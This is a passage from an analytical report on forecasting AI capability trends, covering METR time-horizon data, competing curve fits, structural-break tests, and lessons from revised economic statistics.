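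A forecaster who accepts that the trend changed still has to decide when. There are nine systems since 2024, so dropping the first two or three could change the fitted trend. Choosing a start date because the graph appears to bend there also tends to exaggerate the bend. Formal tests for a structural break try to account for the date having been chosen by looking at the data.

The apparent change might also come from the measure, because the fit from 2024 begins in the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length. The record-setting systems from 2025 allow a rough check, because their time horizons were all above 30 minutes. METR's January estimates are 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A line through these four points has a doubling time of about 120 days. That is slower than the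 89 days from 2024, as Fithian's result would suggest, but still much faster than 196 days. Four points can't settle the question, but they suggest that the uneven scale explains only part of the apparent change.

Claims of a further acceleration since 2025 also depend on the base period. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) relative to progress from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Yet in the time-horizon series, growth in roughly the same years looks unusually fast. The two series cover different systems and skills, so both descriptions could be right, but a forecaster who uses only one series could easily misjudge the normal rate of growth.

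The fitted trend also depends on which models are included at the end of the series. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone can be fitted with a single jump at Claude Mythos and the same growth rate before and after. Including models that Anthropic has used internally but not released makes a lasting acceleration more plausible, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The two readings lead to different long-range forecasts because a single jump changes only the level of the trend, while a lasting acceleration changes its slope.

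### Four curves through the same points

All of these fits assume a constant doubling time within the base period. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested that assumption with a statistical model like those used to grade exams. The model assigns an ability to each AI system and a difficulty to each task. Difficulty rises with the time a person needs to complete the task, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss estimated the abilities and difficulties together and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time.

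The linear shape corresponds to a constant doubling time, which Moss put at 4.3 months, close to METR's 131 days. Growth speeds up in the quadratic shape and can speed up or slow down in the power law, while the saturating shape levels off. On the systems METR had measured with its enlarged suite, all four fit about equally well, by a score that estimates how well each would predict results left out of the fit. Their average crossing dates, with 95% intervals, differ much more.

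| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

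The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Moss's linear curve reaches a one-month horizon a year later than the 131-day projection in the work-month example. Since the doubling times are nearly the same, the two calculations must differ in their starting level or in the number of hours they use for a month.

Moss proposed a stricter definition of the 80% horizon, which requires 80% success on a random task of a given length, including the unusually hard ones. The looser definition considers only a task of average difficulty for its length. With the linear shape, the stricter definition delays the one-month and 125-year crossings equally, by 20 months. An error in the base level would also shift both crossings by the same amount.

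All of Moss's intervals are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats human completion times as exactly known.

Thomas Kwa of METR suggested in a reply to Moss that a longer base period might show which shape is right. Kwa noted that the data go back to GPT-2 and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. When Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined record, their scores were even closer together than before. Systems older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, put a visible kink in the series that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave these older systems out.

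The kink is one reason forecasters can't choose the curve and the base period separately. Suppose growth was slow until 2024 and has been fast but constant since then. A quadratic curve fitted to all the years would show steady acceleration instead of a single change, and would project still faster growth after 2025. A straight line fitted to all the years would average the two rates and project growth that is too slow. A straight line fitted from 2024 would be right, and so would two straight lines joined at the break. Moss considered a two-line model with a break around the release of o1 but did not fit it to the data. The model seemed to match METR's original graph better than one line.

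### The S-curve dispute

If growth in time horizons is already slowing, every date in the tables above is too early. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support this possibility about as well as they support exponential growth. They took 15 frontier systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons:

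h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date and γ is a ceiling that the horizon approaches but never reaches. The curve steepens until its inflection point, where h is half of γ, and then flattens. In the best fit, the inflection fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Ge and colleagues did not present this as a rigorous forecast. They called continued exponential growth plausible and wrote that the data alone could not rule out either view.

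Ge and colleagues' result depends on their choice to minimize squared errors in minutes, which in effect shortens the base period. On that scale, a fitted value twice as high as GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds only 29 to the total, while an error of just 10% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, adds 299. The systems from 2019 to 2023 are in the dataset, but they have almost no effect on where the curve bends. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every system. Measured in minutes, the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its line to minimize that error, and Ge and colleagues note that the two are not directly comparable.

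Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement in AI. Without one, the same progress can look exponential on one measure and flat on another. A claim that AI capability as a whole is slowing needs such a scale, but a forecast that a time horizon will reach 167 hours doesn't, because it is only about the measured quantity.

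The formula for the S-curve also bears out METR's objection that early data cannot pin down the ceiling. Well before the inflection, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost exactly

h ≈ γ e^(δ₁d + δ₂)

Doubling γ and subtracting ln 2 from δ₂ leaves this expression unchanged. A curve with twice the ceiling and an inflection one doubling time later therefore fits the early data equally well, as does one with a thousand times the ceiling and an inflection ten doubling times later. Estimating the ceiling requires points that have begun to fall below the exponential, and when there are few of them, the estimate depends largely on noise in the measurements of the newest systems. Ge and colleagues report that METR's attempt to fit an S-curve put the inflection far in the future.

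Measurements published since February 2026 contradict the simple S-curve. The curve's inflection is in June 2025, and the horizon there is half the ceiling. In METR's data at the time, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was already above this, but its interval included 200 minutes. Even the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, is more than 1.5 times the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among S-curves that people announced too early, ahead of repeated official predictions that the growth of solar power was about to level off.

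Ge and colleagues' other model treats the time horizon as the product of two parts, the ability of the underlying model and the ability added by training it to reason, and gives each part its own S-curve. A product of several S-curves whose inflections come one after another can look exponential for years, because one part speeds up as another levels off. Growth stops only when no new part arrives. The fit put the inflection for underlying ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. This model is harder to test because its projections are similar to METR's exponential up to about July 2026, so the result for Opus 4.6 can't distinguish the two.

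METR's test had stopped being informative by the time the trends fitted from different start dates diverged. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated three months before METR's notice about measurements above 16 hours. On a saturated suite, a real slowdown and continued exponential growth could produce much the same scores.

The evidence from the second half of 2026 comes from other measures, and most of it counts against a plateau. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The clearest gains were on work that a computer can check. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Infobae reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence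 in that conclusion. However, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's records of real work inside the company, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. The two-part model could still be right about a later slowdown, but only if one appears in tasks that computers can check, since those make up nearly all of the data behind the model.

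With no theory of when growth will slow, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If a trend is T years old, one version of this rule gives the chance that it will change within the next s years as

s / (T + s)

The rule counts a trend's age from the last time the trend changed. Dated from 2019, the trend is seven years old in 2026, and the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If the doubling time shortened at the start of 2024, the present trend is only about two years old, and that chance rises to 50%.

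## Statistical tests for a change in trend and for the choice of window

How long the time-horizon trend is likely to last depends on whether its growth rate changed in 2024. Economists call such a change a structural break, and they test for one because a break in inflation or national output can ruin a forecast fitted to earlier years. Most of the tests compare the fit of one line to the data with the fit of two. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so each test has a threshold for how much better they must fit for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The right threshold depends on what the forecaster knew before looking at the data.

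### A break on a known date

The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, assumes that the forecaster fixed the date for reasons unconnected with the measurements. One such date might be September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The forecaster fits one line to all n observations and adds up the squared distances from it, which gives R₀. Separate lines through the observations before and after the date give a smaller total, R₁. The test statistic is

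F = [(R₀ − R₁) / 2] / [R₁ / (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of coefficients the second line adds, a level and a slope, and n − 4 is the number of observations minus the four fitted coefficients. If a single line is correct, and the errors around it are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance at all dates, then F exceeds 4.10 in 5% of samples of 14 observations.

AI data fit these assumptions poorly. If shocks are permanent, a series can drift away from its trend line and not return, which looks just like a break. The newest systems also tend to have the largest measurement errors, and the Chow test finds breaks too often when the shorter segment is the noisier one.

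A large F can come from a jump in level, a change in slope, or both. The difference matters for a long-range forecast, so a forecaster should also test the slope alone by comparing the fit of two parallel lines with that of two lines whose slopes can differ.

### A date found by searching

Most forecasters suspect a break because they have seen a bend in the graph. The Chow threshold is then too low, because picking a date from the graph amounts to testing many dates. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

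The sup-F test, for which the econometrician Donald Andrews published thresholds in 1993, accounts for searching for the break date. It calculates F at every candidate date, keeps the largest value, and compares it with the largest value expected by chance in a series without a break. For a straight line fitted to a long series, the 5% threshold is 5.86, compared with 3.00 for a single date chosen in advance. The search usually skips the first and last 15% of the observations, because a line through two or three points can fit almost perfectly by chance. Forecasters are most interested in recent breaks, but in a series of 14 systems the test can't check for a break just before the last two.

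Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, reported that the 1993 thresholds for models with eight coefficients were too small, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time. The threshold tables also assume a long series and an explanatory variable that does not trend, but the explanatory variable in a trend line is the date, which rises steadily.

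O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or when the size of the errors varies. They proposed a "wild bootstrap", which builds a threshold from the data being tested. In its simplest form, the forecaster fits one line, flips the sign of each residual at random, and adds the residuals back to the line. The resulting artificial series has no break, but each error is the same size as in the real series. The forecaster repeats this thousands of times and records the largest F each time, which shows how high F goes by chance. This method suits AI series better than a published table, though it still treats the errors as independent.

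The Bai–Perron method tests for several breaks. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether adding one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. Each extra break adds a date, a level and a slope, so fitting two breaks to a series of 14 observations means estimating eight numbers, with fewer than five observations per segment on average. With a series this short, a forecaster who believes that growth changed in both 2024 and late 2025 will need reasons from outside the series.

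Segmented regression usually forces the lines to meet at the break:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. Because the lines have to meet, a one-off jump in the data will appear as a change in slope. Forecasters often decide whether to include the break with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = n ln(R/n) + p ln n

where R is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of fitted quantities. The fit with the lower BIC wins. The formula charges for each added quantity, but it doesn't fix a false-alarm rate.

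The table gives the fall in squared error needed to accept a break under each of the three rules when fitting two unconnected lines. The BIC calculation counts the searched break date as a fitted parameter.

| Observations | Chow test, known date | Sup-F, long-series threshold | BIC, searched date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 66% | 50% |
| 14 | 45% | 54% | 43% |
| 20 | 31% | 42% | 36% |

BIC accepts a break on less evidence than sup-F at all three series lengths. With ten observations, the sup-F requirement is barely above the Chow requirement, but searching for the break date must raise it by more than that. The sup-F figure is too low because it uses the long-series threshold, which ignores how poorly ten observations measure the size of the errors.

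### What 10 to 20 observations can reveal

Suppose that a new system sets a record every three months, that horizons typically lie half a doubling from the trend, and that growth starts at one doubling every seven months. The growth rate changes halfway through the data, on a date known in advance. For a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the growth rate must rise to about 2.7 times its old value with 10 observations, 2 times with 14, and 1.5 times with 20.

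A recent break is much harder to detect. If only the last three of 14 observations come after the break, growth must rise to about 3.6 times the old rate for a test to find it. All of these thresholds are higher if the test must also search for the date of the break. Finding no break in a short series is therefore weak evidence that the trend has stayed the same.

METR's own series suits the test better than this example does, because its five pre-2024 systems span nearly five years. With the same scatter, the test could detect a break fixed in advance at January 2024 if growth rose by about 1.2 doublings a year. METR's fits from 2019 and from 2024 differ by 2.2 doublings a year, so the Chow test would very probably detect a break there, but it could not distinguish faster progress from the effects of the change in the type of task or the uneven scale of human completion times.

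### How much old data to keep

After finding a break, a forecaster still has to choose which data to use. An expanding window keeps all past observations and adds each new one. A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. The expanding window gives steadier estimates than the rolling window but adapts more slowly after a break.

Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, describe the trade-off: data from before a break bias the forecast but may reduce its variance. The random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs shows how it works. Suppose there have been m changes since the break and the forecaster also keeps v changes from before it. The average growth rate differs by δ across the break, and each change has a random shock with variance σ². The expected squared error in the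 estimated growth rate is

(vδ / (m + v))² + σ² / (m + v)

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as old data make up more of the window. The second is the variance, which shrinks with every added observation. Keeping all v old changes gives a smaller error than dropping them if

δ² < σ² (1/m + 1/v)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the estimated break. Including old data therefore improves the forecast if the true break is smaller than one standard error and worsens it if the break is larger. A test at the 5% level usually detects a break only when the estimate is at least about two standard errors. This makes a significance test too cautious a rule for choosing a window, because it will often miss a true break of between one and two standard errors, even though dropping the old data would improve the forecast.

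Keeping part of the old data can be better than keeping all or none of it. Suppose there are four changes since the break and 12 before it, and δ is half of σ. The expected squared error is then 0.25σ² with none of the old changes, 0.20σ² with all 12, and 0.19σ² with only the last four before the break. The best window is the same for every forecast horizon, because a longer horizon multiplies the squared bias and the variance by the same factor.

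Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that using data from before a break can be optimal in regression models more generally. In practice, though, the forecaster knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Another paper by Pesaran and Timmermann proposes testing backwards from the newest data until the accumulated errors signal a change. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* adds that approximations that assume a long series can fail even when the whole record is long, because the part after the break is usually short. For the models in that paper, which predict a series from its own past values, the best window also depends on whether the break was upward or downward.

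Averaging forecasts from several windows removes the need to date the break. In the random-walk model, an average over many windows has less bias than a forecast from the full record, and a smaller squared error unless the break is very small. For METR's series, trends fitted from 2019, 2023 and 2024 onward give projected waits for month-long tasks that average 689 days from November 2025, which gives October 2027. Averaging only three windows is a crude version of the method, but the forecast does not depend on a single start date.

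The choice of window can also decide which of two forecasting methods appears more accurate, and a researcher who tries several window lengths may report only the most favourable one. To address this, Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue run the comparison at every window length in a range, then compare the largest or average test statistic with a threshold that allows for the search. This applies the reasoning behind sup-F to window lengths instead of break dates. In a series of 14 observations, however, a window of eight leaves six one-step forecasts to score and a window of ten leaves four, so the formal test has very little data. A forecaster can still show the result at every length.

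### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged curves by how well they predicted data not used in the fit. Its four measures included the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with an earlier result for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems.

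Both new indices used the same kind of model as the ECI, applied to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. For WeirdML V2, Epoch AI first adjusted the scores for what a system could get by guessing and for the maximum achievable on each question.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | How capability grows |
|---|---|
| Global linear | At one constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Along separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
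| Piecewise linear | Along one line, or two if BIC favours a break |
| Log-augmented linear | With slowly increasing speed |
| Quadratic | With speed that rises steadily |
| Power law | As a power of time greater than one |
| Exponential | By a growing amount in each period |
| Hyperbolic | Towards infinity at a finite date |

For time horizons, which were already in logarithms, the exponential curve means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

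Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, and its main conclusions held under all of them. The usual method keeps only systems that set a record on release. The second keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third turns the record into a daily series by carrying the best score forward until a better one arrives. The fourth draws a straight line between successive records, which keeps a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

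Epoch AI ran the test with expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, scored its predictions of later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. For time horizons, the first window ended in January 2024. The first windows ended in June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2, so that each curve started with at least four or five points. Epoch AI measured errors on the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It decided in advance to use six months as the main distance, which removed one opportunity to pick a favourable result. For the two release-based preparations, it averaged the errors both by release and by day.

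Epoch AI checked how firmly the data supported the winning curve by leaving out each observation in turn or, for a daily series, each continuous tenth of the data. It added any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials to a set of best performers. In a series of 20 points or fewer, each trial is at least 5% of the total, so a curve could enter the set because leaving out a single system let it win once. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate and does not offer it as a formal test.

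Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, compared with a single line fitted from 2023. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other curves with rising growth also predicted well on each individual measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and long-range forecasts remain highly uncertain, as with Moss's four curves.

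On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so any test would have little chance of detecting an acceleration even if one had occurred.

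The three accelerating measures all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. This makes them closer to three measurements of one development than to three independent confirmations. The comparison also involves some hindsight. Each fit used only data from inside its window, but Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had no reason to include a reasoning split.

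### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The choice of comparison period is harder to settle in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because outsiders cannot repeat most of the analysis. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main public result is a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

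The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest would mean almost no acceleration. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

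#### The date of the break

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis from the spring, shows how much the estimated change in trend depends on the date chosen for the break. Anthropic had published its own fits when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Moving the break hardly changed the earlier rate, which rested on years of data, but it more than doubled the later rate, because very few models remained after the break and Mythos Preview had scored about eight points above Opus 4.6.

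METR's estimate, which includes another half-year of models, is close to the 1.86 and well below the 4.28. A forecaster who had started from Opus 4.6 in April would have projected growth more than twice as fast as METR later measured.

Those additional models also allow a cleaner test than the full series does. The idea of a break around Opus 4.5 was public by April, so the proposed break date was known in advance for models scored after that. Comparing only those models with a projection of the old trend would avoid most of the statistical penalty for searching for a break date.

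#### A jump or a steeper slope

Unreleased models account for the difference between the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9. The unreleased models that The Indian Express lists are from 2022 and the second half of 2026. If the comparison period has none, the end of the series includes a kind of system that the middle lacks. A company's internal models tend to be ahead of its public ones, so this would make the recent trend somewhat steeper.

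dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different models and break dates. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fitted the data quite well. Delaying the change in slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. Both figures are below 1.9, since the jump accounts for part of the rise that METR's fit assigns to the slope.

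dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within about 1.7 points of them, and suspects that each pair comes from the same underlying model. If so, the series has fewer independent observations than points, and any interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. dprkay allows that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

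#### The comparison period

METR's statement that progress has doubled uses the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. A year of growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate equals nearly 23 months of earlier progress, which is longer than the baseline period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes another version from METR, in which the past year's progress matches that from October 2023 to October 2025. The two versions agree only if growth was about as fast in the months before March 2024 as during the baseline period.

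METR's caveat about unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 affects the size of the estimated speed-up. dprkay puts the recent slope in METR's chart at about 29 points a year, and Anthropic's fit put the earlier slope at 15.5, which makes the speed-up about 1.9 times. If a normal pace would have been 20 points a year, the same recent growth would be a speed-up of only 1.45 times. METR's list of limitations, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also gives reasons why the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

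Models from other companies provide a rough baseline. When METR included all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In the public ECI, growth in the best scores roughly doubled in the second half of 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Growth in Anthropic's own scores did not speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Growth in the best scores overall has sped up only once, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's break was the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, METR's comparison period covers the last months before Anthropic caught up with a change that had already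 happened elsewhere.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% according to Bot Mutiny, to the use of AI in research. However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A break test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it uses only scores and dates.

A long forecast depends more on why growth sped up than on the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Someone who extends the recent trend will use about 29 points a year whether the earlier rate was 15 or 20. That rate may hold constant if the speed-up came from a one-time change in training, but it could keep rising if the cause was AI systems that help to build their successors. It could also fall back. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if scaling reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) has driven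 recent growth, the pace depends on how long that scaling can continue, probably not much more than another year.

A combined series can accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd gives the example of leading AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, but OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share rose, the growth rate of the total moved towards Anthropic's. A break test on the total could detect a change in growth that occurred at neither company, so it is worth fitting a trend to each developer before fitting one to the frontier.

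### A procedure for short series

With so few observations, a forecaster will learn more from seeing how the estimate changes with the base period than from a single test result. It is safest to write down the base period, the rule for including systems and the shape of the curve before fitting anything. If there is a reason to expect a break, such as a new training method, its date should be recorded then too. A test for a break at that date can use the Chow threshold, but a date chosen after looking at the graph needs sup-F or a bootstrap.

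The next step is to refit the trend from every possible start date and plot the growth rate, with error bars, against the start date. If the estimate changes once and then settles, a break is likely. If it keeps drifting, the growth rate may be changing continuously, and a curve may fit the data better than two straight lines. The doubling time in METR's data shortens as the start date moves from 2019 to 2024, but lengthens again, to about 120 days, for the four record-setting systems of 2025. The estimate has therefore not settled, though the final increase in doubling time may be noise.

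Leaving out each of the four 2025 systems in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them. The doubling time and the date for month-long tasks, projected from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, change as follows.

| System left out | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | July 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 158 days | January 2028 |
| o3 | 111 days | May 2027 |
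| GPT-5 | 124 days | July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95 days | March 2027 |

Leaving out the first or last system moves the date by four to six months, while leaving out GPT-5, near the middle, hardly moves it. The projection in the last row still starts from Opus 4.5's horizon, so its date shifts only because the growth rate changes. If the forecaster also dropped Opus 4.5 as the base level, the projection would have to start from GPT-5, which would shift the date again. In a longer series, it is worth leaving out pairs of systems that share an underlying model, since dropping only one leaves most of their influence in place.

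The published forecast should give the date from the base period chosen in advance, followed by the earliest and latest dates from all the refits. For month-long tasks, the refits for the three start years and the four omissions give dates from February 2027 to July 2028. This range is not a confidence interval, because nobody knows how likely each refit is to be right. It also leaves out measurement error and any future change in the trend.

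## What revised economic statistics show about projections

Refitting a trend from many start dates tests how much the choice of base period matters. But every refit uses today's data, while earlier forecasters used figures that statisticians have since revised. Economists have the longest record of this problem, because governments publish a first estimate of national output within weeks and then revise it for years.

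### Rerunning a forecast on the data of the time

A researcher who tests an old forecasting method on today's data is using information that nobody had at the time. A real-time dataset avoids this by keeping each past version of the data, called a vintage. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) presents one for the US economy, with a snapshot from the middle of each quarter since November 1965. The August 1968 snapshot contains the output figures, from early 1947 to the second quarter of 1968, that a forecaster could have looked up on August 15 of that year. Assembling the dataset took eight years, partly because old publications often printed revisions without saying when they had come out. The Philadelphia Fed still updates it every month as the *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*.

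Some growth rates changed a great deal between vintages. The table gives average yearly growth from the end of 1989 to the end of 1994.

| Series | 1995 vintage | 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Business investment | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Consumer spending on durable goods | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The revision cut the growth rate of business investment from 5.7% a year to 2.7%, which lengthens its doubling time from 12.5 years to 26. Most of the revision came from US statisticians' switch in 1996 to chain weighting, which keeps updating the prices used to value output. Until then, they had valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Computers were expensive in 1987, so at 1987 prices the cheaper computers of the 1990s counted as a very large rise in investment. Chain weighting removed much of that rise. Under the old method, each change of base year also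 altered growth rates for the distant past.

Croushore and Stark then tested whether the data vintage affects forecasts. Their model predicted growth over the coming year from growth in the previous four quarters. They fitted it to the data available in November 1965, then refitted it to each new quarterly vintage. They repeated this with the August 1999 vintage, cut off at each date in turn. The typical error, measured against the 1999 figures, was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with revised data. Using revised data made almost no difference on average, probably because the model's own errors were much larger than the revisions. Within individual five-year periods, the two errors differed by more, around 0.2 points.

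The choice of data vintage for scoring the forecasts mattered more. The error of forecasts made with real-time data rose to 2.67 points when they were scored against figures published a year after the forecast period, and to 2.80 points against the last figures before the next major revision. Forecasters should therefore say in advance which vintage will be used to score a forecast of any quantity that may be revised.

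### News and noise

Only some revisions are predictable. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) describe two extreme cases. In one, the first figure is the true value plus a measurement error, or noise. The revision removes this error, so the first figure helps to predict the revision. In the other, the first figure is the best possible forecast of the revised one. The revision then contains only news, meaning information that arrived later, which the first figure can't help to predict.

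Two regressions tell the cases apart:

revision = a + b × (first figure) + error

revision = c + d × (revised figure) + error

If revisions are pure news, a and b are zero, and if they are pure noise, c and d are zero. Real series can also fall between these extremes, with both slopes nonzero.

Suppose a statistical office publishes a growth rate and later revises it by one percentage point. The table lists four equally likely outcomes for each case, with the revision in brackets.

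| Noise: first figure → revised figure | News: first figure → revised figure |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 (+1) | 2 → 1 (−1) |
| 3 → 2 (−1) | 2 → 3 (+1) |
| 3 → 4 (+1) | 4 → 3 (−1) |
| 5 → 4 (−1) | 4 → 5 (+1) |

In the noise column, the lowest first figure always rises and the highest always falls. The first regression gives a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, and the second gives c = 0 and d = 0. In the news column, first figures of 2 and 4 are each as likely to rise as to fall. The first regression gives a = 0 and b = 0, and the second gives c = −1.5 and d = 0.5.

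A forecaster who knows the noise pattern can correct a new figure on the day it comes out. The expected revised value is 1.5 + 0.5 × (first figure), so a reported 5% becomes 4% and a reported 1% becomes 2%. This halves the average squared error. With news, the first figure is already the best estimate of the revised value, and the forecaster can only widen the error bars. If a is nonzero and b is zero, revisions raise or lower the figures on average, and a forecaster can allow for that in advance too. Estimating the coefficients for these corrections requires a record of past revisions.

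Mankiw and Shapiro applied the tests to US gross national product (GNP), the output of a country's residents, for the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. They compared the estimates published around the end of each quarter with the figures as of February 1985. Revisions to the real growth estimate made 15 days after the quarter had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. If that estimate showed no growth, the final figure had an 18% chance of exceeding 2%. *The Nature of GNP Revisions* reports an average revision of 1.6 points, ignoring sign, for 1974–1984, when growth averaged 2.9%.

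The revisions were large, but they seemed to reflect new information ("news") rather than measurement error ("noise"). A regression of the revisions on the 15-day estimate of real growth gave a slope of −0.01, far from statistically significant. Revisions from the 75-day estimate to the final one had a correlation of 0.44 with the final figure. News also makes revised figures more variable than first ones, and the standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 points in the earliest estimates to 4.6 in the final ones. Interest rates and stock returns did not help to predict the revisions. However, the tests used only 28 quarters of data, so they could have missed a modest amount of noise.

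Preliminary figures for the US money supply, by contrast, behaved like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference comes from how the two agencies work. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GNP, meet to evaluate and adjust the estimates before release. The Federal Reserve controls the money supply as well as measuring it, and may be reluctant to use judgement to adjust its figures. An AI test score that nobody has adjusted for luck should behave more like the preliminary money supply figures.

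An error of 2.2 points in one quarter's annualized growth makes the estimated level of output wrong by about half a percent. If output grows 2.4% a year, this shifts the date it is projected to reach a given level by less than three months. The shift is much larger if a forecaster treats that quarter's growth as the trend.

### Revised data or a revised trend

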